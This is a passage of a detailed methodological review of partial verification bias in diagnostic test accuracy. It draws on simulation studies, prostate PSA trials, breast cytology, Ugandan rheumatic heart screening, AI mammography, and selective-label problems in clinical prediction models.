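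Cronin and Vickers checked published studies for the same weakness. In a prostate screening study, one extra cancer among some 2,300 men with very low scores would have cut the corrected AUC from 0.86 to 0.78. The corrected estimate was much more stable in a heart-scan study of 14,273 patients by Miller and colleagues. Doctors verified only 97 of the 6,745 negatives, but 32 of those 97 had coronary disease. The corrected sensitivity was 65%, and it would have been 68% with 25 false negatives instead of 32, or 62% with 40. The published interval of 63% to 68% still looks too narrow, and Cronin and Vickers suspect that the bootstrap did not repeat the original selection of variables. Under the Begg–Greenes variance formula, uncertainty about the negatives alone would give an interval of at least six percentage points on either side of the estimate.

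### Simulations that leave out the hardest cases

The simulations by Arifin and Yusof appear to show a different problem, in which the corrections make sensitivity too low. Here are the average estimates for a true sensitivity of 90%, with a specificity of 60% and a prevalence of 10%:

| Method | 1,000 patients | 200 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone verified | 89.9% | 87.5% |
| Naive | 94.7% | 91.0% |
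| Begg–Greenes or weighting | 90.0% | 83.7% |
| Multiple imputation | 88.9% | 80.0% |

Arifin and Yusof discarded every data set with an empty cell in its two-by-two table, including those in which none of the verified negatives had the disease. This explains why the naive estimate seems to be the best of all with 200 patients, and why even full verification, which has no missing data to cause a bias, gives 87.5%.

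That rule removes a large share of the small studies. Each simulated patient has a 0.4% chance of being a verified false negative (10% prevalence, times a 10% chance that the test misses the disease, times a 40% chance of verification), so about 45% of samples of 200 would contain none. In the remaining samples, the Begg–Greenes formula should average about 84%, which matches the table. If Arifin and Yusof had kept the samples with no verified false negatives, each of which has a corrected sensitivity of 100%, the average would have been about 91%. The six-point shortfall in the table therefore comes from excluding those samples, not from a downward bias in the formula.

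Multiple imputation was lower still, which Arifin and Yusof call unexpected. A likely reason is that it redraws the disease rate in each round. When only one or two verified negatives have the disease, the rate is very uncertain, and redrawing it on the log-odds scale raises the average rate, so the method fills in too many missed patients.

These simulations were mainly meant to test resampling methods. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, draw repeated samples from the verified patients, favouring the kinds of patient that doctors rarely verified. Each sample then resembles the whole study, so researchers can analyse it with ordinary methods. The 2025 paper adds a version that draws as many patients as the original study had, and another that also draws equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients.

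All three had little bias but were less precise than the older corrections. With 200 patients, a prevalence of 40% and a true sensitivity and specificity of 60%, the standard error of sensitivity was 7.2 percentage points for Begg–Greenes, 10.5 for the 2022 method, and 9.0 and 8.4 for the two newer versions. The 2025 paper describes the last two figures as comparable to existing methods. In principle, averaging 1,000 weighted resamples should give almost exactly the weighted estimate, with the same standard error. The published standard errors are close to what a single resample per data set would produce, so the extra error may come from the way Arifin and Yusof ran the simulation. In any case, drawing the same verified patients more often adds no information about the patients the test missed.

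The same paper applies the methods to the diaphanography data, where Begg–Greenes and weighting both give a sensitivity of 29.2%. The 95% interval is 13% to 45% for Begg–Greenes and 18% to 55% for weighting. Arifin and Yusof suggest that the intervals may differ because one method estimates the probability of disease and the other the probability of verification. But the two corrections are equivalent here, so a simpler explanation is that Arifin and Yusof computed one interval with a symmetric formula and the other with bootstrap percentiles.

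### Wrong equations and wrong assumptions

Some simulations deliberately break an assumption. Alonzo and Pepe tested their corrections for score-based tests by using wrong equations for verification or disease. According to Alonzo, the results agreed with the algebra, and the doubly robust ROC curve stayed unbiased when only one equation was wrong. However, the data in these simulations were still missing at random.

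*Correcting for partial verification bias* compared correction methods on deep vein thrombosis data by hiding real patients' results, using several rules and hiding varying numbers, instead of inventing patients. This keeps the real relationships between the test, the disease and other patient information, so only the pattern of missing results is artificial. But Begg–Greenes and multiple imputation did equally well only when the analyst knew the rule that determined which results were missing, and researchers usually don't know that rule in a real hospital.

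Hu and colleagues simulated verification that depends on the disease itself. In one scenario, the odds of verification were 7.4 times as high for diseased patients as for healthy ones with the same score and covariates. The true AUC was 0.776, and the naive AUC averaged about 0.69. A correction that assumed data missing at random averaged about 0.75, removing roughly 70% of the bias.

Adding patients did not remove the remaining bias. The corrected AUC was 3.3% too low with 5,000 patients and 3.2% too low with 10,000, while its random error shrank. A 95% interval correctly sized for the random error would contain the true AUC about 40% of the time with 5,000 patients and about 15% of the time with 10,000, because the larger study would give a narrower interval around nearly the same wrong value.

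Hu and colleagues' own method, which models the effect of disease on verification, was off by less than 0.2% in that scenario, but they had generated the data from the same equations the method fits, which gave it an advantage. When they added a squared term to the data and left it out of the fitted equations, the estimated AUC was still accurate to about 0.2%, but the estimated sensitivity at 90% specificity was 3.6% too high. The 95% intervals for that sensitivity contained the true value 90% of the time with 5,000 patients and 84% of the time with 10,000.

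They also applied the methods to a memory test for Alzheimer's disease, using 15,564 people aged 65 to 70. The reference standard was a brain autopsy, and 90% of the results were missing. The AUC was 0.58 assuming the results were missing at random and 0.79 with their method. An earlier weighting method that also allows disease to affect verification gave 0.74, with an interval from −1.3 to 2.8, although an AUC can only be between 0 and 1. The true AUC was known in the simulations but not for these patients, so choosing between 0.58 and 0.79 depends on an assumption about who had an autopsy.

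### Leaving cases out or using a weaker check

If some patients can't have the preferred reference standard, researchers can leave them unverified and correct for the missing results, or give them a weaker check. Xu, Stanford and colleagues (2018) compared these two options in simulations, calling the weaker check a "brass standard". For the second option, they derived an equation to correct the index test's sensitivity and specificity, rather than treating both checks as equally good.

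For diseases with a prevalence below 1%, leaving patients unverified gave less biased and more precise estimates than giving them the weaker check. Between 1% and 10%, the weaker check did better if its own sensitivity and specificity were both above 90%. Above 10%, the weaker check did better if both were above 90% and worse if both were below 80%.

False alarms probably explain the result for rare diseases. Suppose 50 of 10,000 people have a disease and the weaker check has a specificity of 95%. If everyone received that check, it would wrongly label about 500 healthy people as diseased, ten times the number who have the disease. A small error in the assumed specificity would then greatly change the estimated number of missed patients. The exact thresholds of 1% and 10% are less reliable than the general pattern because Xu and colleagues varied only one setting at a time.

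### Splitting a fixed budget

Researchers who can afford a fixed number of checks often spend most of them on flagged cases, which is usually a bad way to measure sensitivity. The Begg–Greenes variance formula gives a better split. Write m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of positives and negatives to verify, and p₁ and p₀ for the shares with the disease. The variance of sensitivity is smallest when

m₁ / m₀ = √[(1 − p₁)/p₁] / √[(1 − p₀)/p₀]

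In Alonzo's example of 1,000 patients, p₁ is 47% and p₀ is 2.4%, so the best split is one positive for every six negatives. Doctors there verified all 170 positives and 83 negatives. The same 253 checks could have covered 36 positives and 217 negatives, chosen at random within each group:

| | 170 positives, 83 negatives | 36 positives, 217 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives expected among those verified | 2 | 5 |
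| 95% interval for sensitivity | ±22 points | ±15 points |
| 95% interval for specificity | ±2 points | ±3 points |
| 95% interval for positive predictive value | ±7.5 points | ±16 points |

The second split estimates sensitivity better but positive predictive value much worse, so the choice depends on which figure the researchers need. Neither split gives a precise sensitivity. To find ten false negatives, researchers would have to verify about 415 of the 830 negatives. Cronin and Vickers also note that verifying a random sample of negatives exposes people with no sign of disease to unnecessary procedures. This problem is serious when the reference standard is a biopsy, but it doesn't arise when the standard is a clinician reading a chart.

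Researchers can review fewer charts if they know roughly where the false negatives are. Tang and colleagues first review a random pilot sample of unflagged charts and divide the unflagged patients into groups by predicted risk. They then allocate the remaining reviews in proportion to Nₕ√[pₕ(1 − pₕ)], where Nₕ is the size of group h and pₕ is its estimated share of missed patients. Large groups and groups with many misses therefore get more reviews. When estimating pₕ, they add half a case to the count of missed patients and one to the number of reviews, so that a group isn't treated as free of disease because the pilot found none. They switch to this allocation only if they expect simple random sampling to have more than 1.1 times its variance.

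Suppose that 16 of the 20 missed patients in Alonzo's example belong to a high-risk group of 200, and the other 4 to a low-risk group of 630. The formula would assign 43 of the 83 checks to the high-risk group and 40 to the low-risk group. The standard error of the estimated number of missed patients would fall from about 13 to about 11. This gain is modest, and the calculation does not account for the checks used in the pilot.

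In 2,000 simulated cohorts of 3,000 patients per setting, Tang and colleagues' intervals contained the true values close to 95% of the time. The risk-based allocation reduced error when misses were concentrated in certain risk groups, but helped little when predicted risk predicted misses poorly. The low-risk group in the example still gets nearly half the checks because it is so large that even a few misses among the 40 reviewed patients would change the estimate.

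## Clinical studies and surveys of published research

Outside simulations, the best test of a correction is a study in which almost everyone receives the reference standard. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial came fairly close. Other researchers had already estimated the accuracy of the blood test used in the trial by correcting results from an ordinary screening study, so their estimate can be compared with the trial's.

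### Prostate biopsies for men with normal PSA

Doctors have typically recommended a prostate biopsy only when a man's PSA exceeds a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre of blood. Cronin and Vickers point out that this leaves doctors with little information about cancer in men below the threshold.

The trial ran from 1993 to 2003 at 221 American centres and tested whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. Its 18,882 participants were men aged 55 or older who had a PSA of 3.0 or less and a normal rectal examination at the start. They had both tests every year for seven years, and doctors recommended a biopsy if PSA rose above 4.0 or the examination was abnormal. At the end, doctors recommended a biopsy to every man not yet diagnosed with cancer, whatever his PSA.

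In the placebo group, 2,950 men who had never had a PSA above 4.0 or an abnormal examination had the final biopsy. Under ordinary care they would have counted as healthy. Pathologists found cancer in 449 of them, or 15%.

Ankerst, Chi and colleagues (2005), in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, calculated the accuracy of PSA in that group. Of 8,575 men with the necessary tests, 5,587 had at least one biopsy, and 1,225 of those had cancer. The last column below follows from the published sensitivities:

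| PSA cut-off (ng/mL) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed, of 1,225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 83.4% | 38.9% | 203 |
| 2.1 | 52.6% | 72.5% | 581 |
| 3.1 | 32.2% | 86.7% | 831 |
| 4.1 | 20.5% | 93.8% | 974 |

At roughly the usual cut-off, the test missed four cancers in five. If doctors had instead biopsied every man at or above 4.1 and a random tenth of the rest, the same men and blood samples would have given a naive sensitivity of about 72% and a naive specificity of about 60%.

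PSA was better at identifying aggressive tumours. Pathologists grade prostate cancer on the Gleason scale, where higher numbers mean the cancer looks more aggressive under the microscope. The AUC was 0.68 for any cancer, 0.78 for grade 7 or above and 0.83 for grade 8 or above, although only 57 men had cancer of grade 8 or above.

### How close the correction came

Punglia and colleagues published a corrected estimate of the PSA test's sensitivity in 2003, using a screening study in St. Louis in which only 705 of 6,691 men had a biopsy. *Lowdown on PSA levels* (Karr, 2003) describes their method. They fitted a logistic regression to the men with biopsies, using data such as PSA, age, race, family history and rectal examination result, and then predicted how many of the other men had cancer. They concluded that the usual PSA threshold may miss up to 82% of cancers in men under 60 and 65% in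 older men, which correspond to sensitivities of 18% and 35%.

Both figures are much closer to the 20.5% in the prevention trial than to the nearly perfect sensitivity that the uncorrected data had suggested. The correction was right on the main practical point, that PSA misses most prostate cancers at the usual cut-off.

The older men are the better comparison because participants in the trial were at least 55 when they joined, and most who reached the final biopsy were over 60. The corrected sensitivity for the older men was 35%, compared with 20.5% in the trial. Part of this gap probably arose because the trial excluded men whose PSA was already above 3.0. This left out many of the cancers that the test detects most easily, which lowered its measured sensitivity. The gap therefore doesn't show how far off the correction was.

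The corrected AUC looks less reliable. Punglia and colleagues reported 0.86 for men under 60, but a figure that high required there to be almost no cancers at very low PSA levels, as described in the simulation section. In the trial, 203 of the 1,225 cancers were in men with a PSA below 1.1, and about 11% of all biopsied men with such low readings had cancer. The trial's AUC was 0.70 for men under 70, though the comparison is loose because these men were older and the entry rule lowers the AUC as well as the sensitivity.

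According to Karr, doctors in St. Louis performed biopsies because PSA was above 2.6, the rectal examination was suspicious, or both. A man with a low PSA and a normal examination therefore had practically no chance of a biopsy, and the regression had to estimate his risk from men with a higher PSA or a suspicious examination. Punglia and colleagues acknowledged that unrecorded facts might also have influenced who had a biopsy.

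Anthony D'Amico, one of Punglia's co-authors, told Karr that lowering the cut-off to 2.6 would catch twice as many cancers in younger men. The trial roughly supports this for its own participants, since 2.6 lies midway between cut-offs with sensitivities of 53% and 32%. But the share of cancer-free men with a positive result would rise from 6% to about 20%. Fritz Schröder and Ries Kranse, who wrote the accompanying editorial, agreed that verification bias had distorted earlier figures but still considered the lower threshold "not ready for routine clinical practice". They expected it to lead to more diagnoses of cancers that would never have caused harm, and a better estimate of sensitivity could not show whether they were right.

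### Men without a biopsy and cancers that biopsies miss

Even in the trial, about a third of the men in the accuracy analysis never had a biopsy. *A tale of two trials*, a review of two prostate cancer prevention trials, reports why men were missing from the main analysis. In the placebo group, 22.8% declined the final biopsy, 7.4% were lost to follow-up, 6.7% died, and the researchers excluded another 5.5%.

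Some partial verification bias probably remains. Men whose PSA rose above 4.0 had an immediate reason for a biopsy. Men with a low PSA might be offered one only at the end of the study, when they could refuse or might already have left. If 80% of men with a high PSA and 64% of the others had a biopsy, the true sensitivity would be about 17% instead of 20.5%. This error is small compared with the one in ordinary screening data.

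A biopsy can also miss cancer because the needle samples only part of the prostate. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a study of cadavers in which taking 12 samples found only 36% to 53% of all cancers, but 80% of clinically significant ones and 85% of large ones. If biopsies missed the same share of cancers at every PSA level, the measured sensitivity of PSA would not change. But large tumours are easier to hit and are also the ones PSA tends to detect, as William Catalona, who ran the St. Louis study, told Karr. The missed cancers are therefore likely to be concentrated among men with low PSA, so the true sensitivity for all cancers is probably below 20.5%.

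Other researchers avoid biopsies by waiting to see which men develop symptoms. A cancer that appears between a negative screen and the next one is called an interval cancer. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* reports a sensitivity of 86.3% at a cut-off of 4 ng/mL when only interval cancers are counted as missed. Correcting for cancers that were present but had not yet caused symptoms lowered the sensitivity to 55.4% and the AUC from 0.96 to 0.77.

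Estimates of the sensitivity of PSA at a cut-off of about 4 are 86%, 55% or 21%, depending on how researchers look for the cancers it missed. The estimates come from different populations and count different cancers as missed. Biopsies find many tumours that would never have caused symptoms, and a doctor may not want the test to detect those. The 86% is too high even for cancers that would eventually cause symptoms, because some that the test missed had not done so by the next screen.

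### Full verification of patients who were already selected

The correction can be just as large in heart disease. Miller and colleagues (2002) verified 1,853 of the 14,273 patients in their heart-scan study, as Cronin and Vickers report. Doctors sent about 23% of patients with positive scans to angiography, but only 1.4% of those with negative scans. Because verification was so uneven, the uncorrected sensitivity would have been about 97%, compared with 65% after correction.

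Studies in which everyone had angiography might seem safer to rely on, because no subject is unverified and there is apparently nothing to correct. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, analyses one by Weiner and colleagues in which all 1,465 subjects had both an exercise stress test and an angiogram. The stress test's sensitivity was 80%, and 26% of people without coronary disease tested positive.

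However, only 61% of the people who tested negative were free of disease. Together with the other two figures, this implies that about 70% of the subjects had coronary disease, a far higher share than among people who see a doctor about chest pain for the first time. People usually have angiography because a doctor already suspects disease. If an abnormal exercise test contributed to that suspicion, the unverified patients are missing from the table, as in the appendicitis study.

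If people with a positive exercise test had been three times as likely to reach angiography as people with a negative one, the true sensitivity would be about 57% rather than the measured 80%, and the true specificity about 89% rather than the measured 74%. Readers can't tell from the published table whether this happened. Researchers can prevent it by asking patients to agree to both procedures before either takes place, though patients who agree may still differ from those who refuse.

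### A correction that probably made the estimate worse

A study of breast cancer diagnosis suggests that a corrected figure is not always an improvement, although the stress echocardiography and heart-scan examples could give the opposite impression.

In fine needle aspiration cytology, a doctor draws cells from a breast lump through a thin needle, and a specialist examines them under a microscope. El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, studied 1,820 breast tumours from the Gustave Roussy Institute in France. The preferred reference standard was histology, the examination of a piece of tissue. Doctors generally used it when the needle test, the imaging or the physical examination suggested cancer, and they monitored most of the other tumours by imaging for 18 months. Leaving out samples that were merely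 suspicious or had too few cells, the results were:

| | Cancer on histology | No cancer on histology | Cancer on follow-up | No cancer on follow-up | Lost to follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle test positive | 803 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 26 |
| Needle test negative | 24 | 115 | 1 | 471 | 160 |

If histology and follow-up are accepted as equally valid reference standards, the needle test detected 815 of 840 cancers, a sensitivity of 97%. When El Chamieh and colleagues treated histology as the only reference standard and applied the Begg–Greenes correction, the estimated sensitivity fell to 86%. Multiple imputation gave an estimate of 87%.

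Histology found cancer in 24 of the 139 test-negative tumours examined, or 17%, and the correction assumed the same rate in the 632 without histology. This adds 109 missed cancers. But doctors had followed 472 of these for 18 months. At a rate of 17%, about 80 of the 472 should have been cancers, and follow-up found one.

If the corrected figure is right, follow-up must have missed almost all of these cancers, but El Chamieh and colleagues assume in another analysis in the same paper that follow-up detects about 85%. It is much more likely that the missing-at-random assumption failed. When a lump went to histology despite a negative needle test, something else usually looked wrong, so those 139 tumours were far more likely to be cancerous than the rest.

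The needle test's sensitivity is somewhat uncertain because 160 tumours were lost to follow-up. It would be about 94% if 17% of those tumours were cancers, and 97% if they resembled the tumours with complete follow-up. El Chamieh and colleagues present the corrected figures as less biased, but the original 97% was probably nearer the truth.

Multiple imputation used more of the patient record than Begg–Greenes did. Its equation included age, tumour size and a standard imaging grade for the risk of cancer, which should distinguish the worrying lumps from the others. Its estimate was still within about a point of the Begg–Greenes estimate, so the extra information did not correct the problem here. The problem can be seen only by checking against the follow-up results, and the stress echocardiography study has no such results for its unverified patients.

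### A random sample of negatives in Uganda

The breast study would have avoided its difficulty if the 139 negatives had been a random sample. Day and colleagues recommended such a sample after their prostate study, and a large screening programme for rheumatic heart disease shows what it can achieve.

Rheumatic heart disease damages the heart valves, and early treatment with antibiotics can slow it. In northern Uganda, nurses screened schoolchildren with handheld ultrasound devices. Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues (2026), in *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, tested the accuracy of this screening in about 11,200 children. All 522 who screened positive had a full heart ultrasound on the same day, which a panel of experts interpreted without knowing the screening result. So did 3,301 of the 10,658 who screened negative, selected at random within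 age groups. After excluding 21 children with other heart conditions, the researchers had these results:

| | Rheumatic heart disease | Normal | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen positive | 98 | 405 | 0 |
| Screen negative | 24 | 3,275 | 7,357 |

The naive estimates were 80.3% for sensitivity and 89.0% for specificity. With multiple imputation, sensitivity fell to 60.0% and specificity rose to 96.3%. By the imputed estimate, the programme misses about two in five affected children, compared with one in five by the naive estimate.

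The Begg–Greenes formula gives a sensitivity of 56%. The difference is probably due to age. The researchers chose more older children for verification so that the verified negatives would resemble the positives, and the unverified negatives were on average more than a year younger. If the disease is less common in younger children, a formula that ignores age assigns too many missed cases to them. The imputation could account for the age difference because the researchers had recorded every child's age and set the sampling rates themselves, so they knew why some children had the full examination and others did not.

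Random selection removed the bias, but the estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% interval for sensitivity of 47% to 74%. The researchers had planned for a margin of 10 percentage points on either side, assuming a sensitivity of 92% and about 29 children with the disease. They found 122 such children but still got a wider interval, partly because sensitivity was much lower than 92%, and proportions near 50% are harder to estimate precisely. The interval is also wider because each of the 24 missed children represents about three in the full programme.

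Rwebembera and colleagues stress that the nurses missed no advanced cases. Of the 24 children they did miss, 20 had stage A, the earliest, and 4 had stage B. This is reassuring, but there were very few advanced cases to miss. Only two of the verified children had stage C, both of whom the nurses caught, and none had stage D. Since no advanced disease was found in 3,299 negatives, there could still be, at the 95% confidence level, up to about seven advanced cases among the 7,357 children who were not examined.

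The naive figures for the four nurses varied widely, with specificity from 77% to 93% and sensitivity from 67% to 100%. The researchers could not adjust these figures because nobody had recorded which nurse screened each unverified child. They suggest that the variation in sensitivity may be due to chance, but also see a possible case for more training.

Uneven verification is a more likely explanation for the differences in specificity. Based on the published figures, the nurse with the lowest specificity had about 105 positives and 320 verified negatives, and the nurse with the highest had about 150 positives and 1,470 verified negatives. If all four nurses screened similar numbers of children, each would have a specificity between 95% and 97%. A supervisor who retrained the nurse with 77% specificity might be responding only to how the researchers drew their sample. The differences in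 sensitivity would remain, but they are based on 10 to 42 cases per nurse.

### How recent studies treat unverified negatives

Random samples of this kind are not yet standard practice. Some researchers count low-risk patients without a biopsy as healthy. *Systematic effects of patient factors and scanner/protocol factors* (2026), which evaluates an MRI measurement for prostate cancer, classified men without a biopsy as free of significant cancer if they had a reassuring scan and a low PSA relative to prostate size. To check for verification bias, the researchers repeated the analysis in the 1,392 patients who had biopsies.

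This comparison is useful for specificity but not for sensitivity. Only a biopsy could show that a man had significant cancer, so both analyses count the same men as having cancer. Sensitivity at any fixed cut-off is therefore identical in both, however many of the men without a biopsy had cancer. The same happens with Alonzo's 1,000 patients: if the 747 unverified patients are counted as healthy, specificity is correct at 90%, but sensitivity is still 98% instead of 80%.

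Breast screening offers a better way to find missed cancers, because many countries keep cancer registries where researchers can look up women a year or two after a negative mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed 13 studies of AI in screening programmes, covering about a million examinations. Seven studies linked negative screens to a registry, and six counted only cancers detected by the screening. Another passage in the review says that eleven studies included interval cancers, but its list of limitations agrees with the lower number. Sossavi and colleagues call verification bias the main limitation of the reference standards in these studies.

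The consequences depend on the question. Researchers don't need to verify negatives to find out which of two screening methods has the higher sensitivity, as long as they verify everyone whom either method flags. If the two groups of women contain the same number of cancers, that number cancels:

cancers found by A / cancers found by B = sensitivity of A / sensitivity of B

Randomisation made the two groups in the Swedish MASAI trial comparable. Radiologists with AI support found 244 cancers in 39,996 women, and pairs of radiologists without AI found 203 in 40,024. AI-supported screening therefore appeared about 20% more sensitive, although these counts don't give the sensitivity of either method. Gommers and colleagues (2026) later published the full results, including interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity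 was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it.

Eleven of the 13 studies were not trials or prospective evaluations of this kind, and most of them simulated the use of AI on old mammograms. In these simulations, AI can flag a woman whom the radiologists cleared and nobody examined further. Researchers have to count that finding as a false alarm unless a registry or a later screen shows cancer. If they count only cancers that the radiologists detected, the radiologists' sensitivity is 100% by definition, and AI can at best equal it.

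A study's design can have the same effect. In a simulation by Yala and colleagues, AI dismissed the mammograms with the lowest risk, and the radiologists' original decisions stood for the rest. The AI could therefore lose cancers but not add any, and 172 were detected, compared with 173 without AI. The review's pooled detection rate, 1.01 times that of conventional reading, combines studies like this with trials in which AI could increase detection. It is reasonable evidence that AI does not lose many of the cancers that radiologists find, but much weaker evidence of how many additional cancers AI might detect.

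In tuberculosis screening, software scores chest X-rays, and people with high scores have a sputum test. The choice of whom to verify can change even the estimated number of people with the disease. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in Lesotho in which the estimated prevalence ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the analysts treated people whose tuberculosis status was unverified. The software's measured accuracy also changed considerably.

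A project in the Philippines considered raising the threshold score at which software for reading X-rays refers people for a laboratory test for tuberculosis. The higher threshold increased the estimated share of tests saved from 25% to 42%, and the estimated share of cases missed from 4% to 10%. But most people with low scores had never had a sputum test, so nobody knows how many cases the software missed at either threshold. Some of the missed cases would be hard to find any other way. In a study in rural South Africa, expert radiologists read the X-rays of 19 of 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis as normal, and almost 80% of confirmed cases had no symptoms.

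A single reference test may miss many cases. Among people living with tuberculosis patients, one routine sputum test found only 7 of the 23 cases present at the start of the study. Chen and colleagues recommend verifying everyone during validation, or verifying a random sample of people with negative scores and weighting the results appropriately. They suggest that programmes with little money repeat a random check from time to time.

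### Why an average across studies can hide the bias

To estimate how much a design flaw typically affects results, reviewers can compare many published studies with and without it. They often summarise each study by its diagnostic odds ratio because it combines sensitivity and specificity in one number. This ratio is a poor measure of the effect of partial verification because the classic form of the bias leaves it unchanged.

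In the Ugandan study, for example, the odds ratio is 33 both among the verified children and after the Begg–Greenes correction, but the correction lowers sensitivity from 80% to 56%. A review that compared a hundred such studies with a hundred fully verified ones would find no average difference in the odds ratio, and a reader could mistakenly conclude that partial verification is harmless.

Differential verification does change the odds ratio. In the earlier example, where doctors telephoned Alonzo's 830 negatives and overlooked half of the patients the test had missed, the ratio rises from 36 to about 73. A review based on odds ratios could therefore rank weak follow-up as a serious flaw and no follow-up as a trivial one, even though dropping the unverified patients inflated sensitivity more in Alonzo's example.

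The odds ratio also changes when doctors use other information to choose whom to verify, as they did in the breast study. The direction of the change depends on what the doctors knew, so averaging across studies may partly cancel the effects. Reviewers would learn more by comparing sensitivity and specificity separately and recording what share of positives and negatives each study verified. Readers could at least use those two shares to calculate how large the classic bias would be.

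## Medical prediction models trained and tested only on checked patients

Most of the index tests discussed so far were scans or blood tests, which work the same way regardless of which patients get the reference standard. But developers often train machine-learning models that predict disease on the verified patients, so selective checking can distort the model itself as well as its measured accuracy.

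Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, give the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if a judge releases them, so release serves as the reference standard. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, observes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

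Training only on tested patients does no harm if outcomes are missing at random given the information the model has, and if some patients of every kind were tested. A flexible model can then learn the risk of untested patients from tested patients with the same record. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on observed outcomes must extrapolate to cases that experts never select, and may get them wrong.

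### Measuring a model on the patients whom doctors tested

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, separated the evaluation problem from the training problem by simulating a model that was already perfect. It gave each of 10,000 patients the correct probability of disease, calculated from two features. They then hid some patients' outcomes under five different rules:

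| Whose outcome is more likely to be observed | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Hard cases, with a predicted risk near 50% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Easy cases, with a predicted risk near 0% or 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Healthy patients | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Diseased patients | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Specificity equals sensitivity in every row. They move together because the selection favours certain or uncertain predictions on both sides of the cut-off, whereas in ordinary partial verification they move in opposite directions.

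In the second and third rows, selection depends only on the model's output, but the predictive value also changes because the patients above the cut-off include both easy and hard cases. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, is preserved. Among patients with a predicted risk of 70%, about 70% of those tested have the disease. The last two rows resemble a case-control study, where selection by disease status does not change sensitivity or specificity. Weighting restored the correct figures under all five rules, but Corbin and colleagues had written the rules and so knew every selection probability.

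They then looked at models that cause their own missing labels. Using Stanford hospital records, they trained three models to predict whether a blood test for haematocrit, troponin I or sodium would come back abnormal. They trained each model on 40,000 test orders from 2015 to 2018 and measured its accuracy on 10,000 from 2020. The models were intended for an alert advising doctors to cancel a test whose result was nearly certain, and a cancelled test produces no label.

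If doctors follow such advice, the easy cases disappear from the data. In a simulated deployment, the AUC measured on the remaining tests was up to 20% too low. A hospital that monitored only those tests might wrongly conclude that the model was getting worse and switch it off.

Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a random share of the alerts and weighting the results from those cases to compensate. If 5% of alerts are withheld, each result gets a weight of 20. They exclude results from tests that doctors ordered despite an alert, because the doctor may have had an unrecorded reason for wanting the test. The weighted AUC matched the true one at every alert threshold, though it became less precise as the share of withheld alerts shrank. Withholding an alert can lead to an extra blood test, which is a small burden for an accurate AUC.

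Selection can also make a new model look better than an old one. Fertility clinics learn whether an embryo leads to a pregnancy only if they transfer it. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* simulates two models that both have an AUC of 0.76 among all embryos. When the first model was used to choose the embryos for transfer and the two models' scores were only weakly correlated (0.25), the first had an AUC of 0.59 among the transferred embryos and the second had 0.74. Embryos with low scores from the first model had already been excluded, so its scores were less able to distinguish among the rest. A clinic's own embryologists would be at the same disadvantage when compared with new software.

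### Counting untested patients as healthy

Developers who want to train a model on all patients often record untested patients as negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, note that many sepsis prediction models are trained this way because they define sepsis by laboratory results. Every sick patient whom doctors failed to test is then labeled healthy in the training data.

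The damage to a model's ranking depends on which patients doctors miss. Chang and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, a model can still learn to rank patients correctly if a higher risk never makes a patient less likely to be tested. But its predicted probabilities would be too low, because some cases of the disease are missing from the labels.

Chang and colleagues simulated two equally large groups of patients and gave each patient ten features. A patient had the disease if a risk score calculated from those features reached 5. In the low-risk group, doctors tested everyone who had the disease. In the high-risk group, they tested only patients with a higher score, plus a small random share of the others. The researchers trained models on the resulting labels and evaluated them against the true disease status. As the testing threshold for the high-risk group rose from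 5 to 7, the share of wrong labels in that group rose from zero to 68%. The AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.90 in the high-risk group and from 0.98 to 0.85 in the low-risk group.

So the model became worse for both groups, especially the one that doctors had tested properly. Most diseased patients in the low-risk group had scores between 5 and 7. In the other group, nearly everyone in that range had gone untested and been counted as healthy, and the model probably applied what it had learned there to both groups. When doctors undertested the low-risk group instead, the AUC barely changed, because that group had fewer diseased patients to miss.

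In a second simulation, the groups had the same features but different signs of disease, as men and women with heart attacks may have. Doctors used the first group's signs to decide whom to test in both groups. In an extreme version with a high testing threshold, the AUC was 0.98 in the first group and 0.71 in the second.

It is less clear whether real hospitals produce labels this bad. Chang and colleagues examined about 418,000 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of American hospital records, and found that for seven of nine common tests, Black patients were significantly less likely than White patients to be tested. They acknowledge that this does not prove undertesting, because proving it would require comparing patients at equal risk.

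### How a normal heart trace can come to predict disease

Leaving untested patients out of the training data avoids these false negatives, but the resulting model can rank untested patients in the wrong order, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows.

Their example is acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Some forms change the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but others can leave it normal. Patients with a normal ECG usually have angiography only if something else raises concern, such as severe symptoms or a blood test result. Those who have it are therefore unusually likely to have disease, and a model trained only on patients who had angiography may learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of disease.

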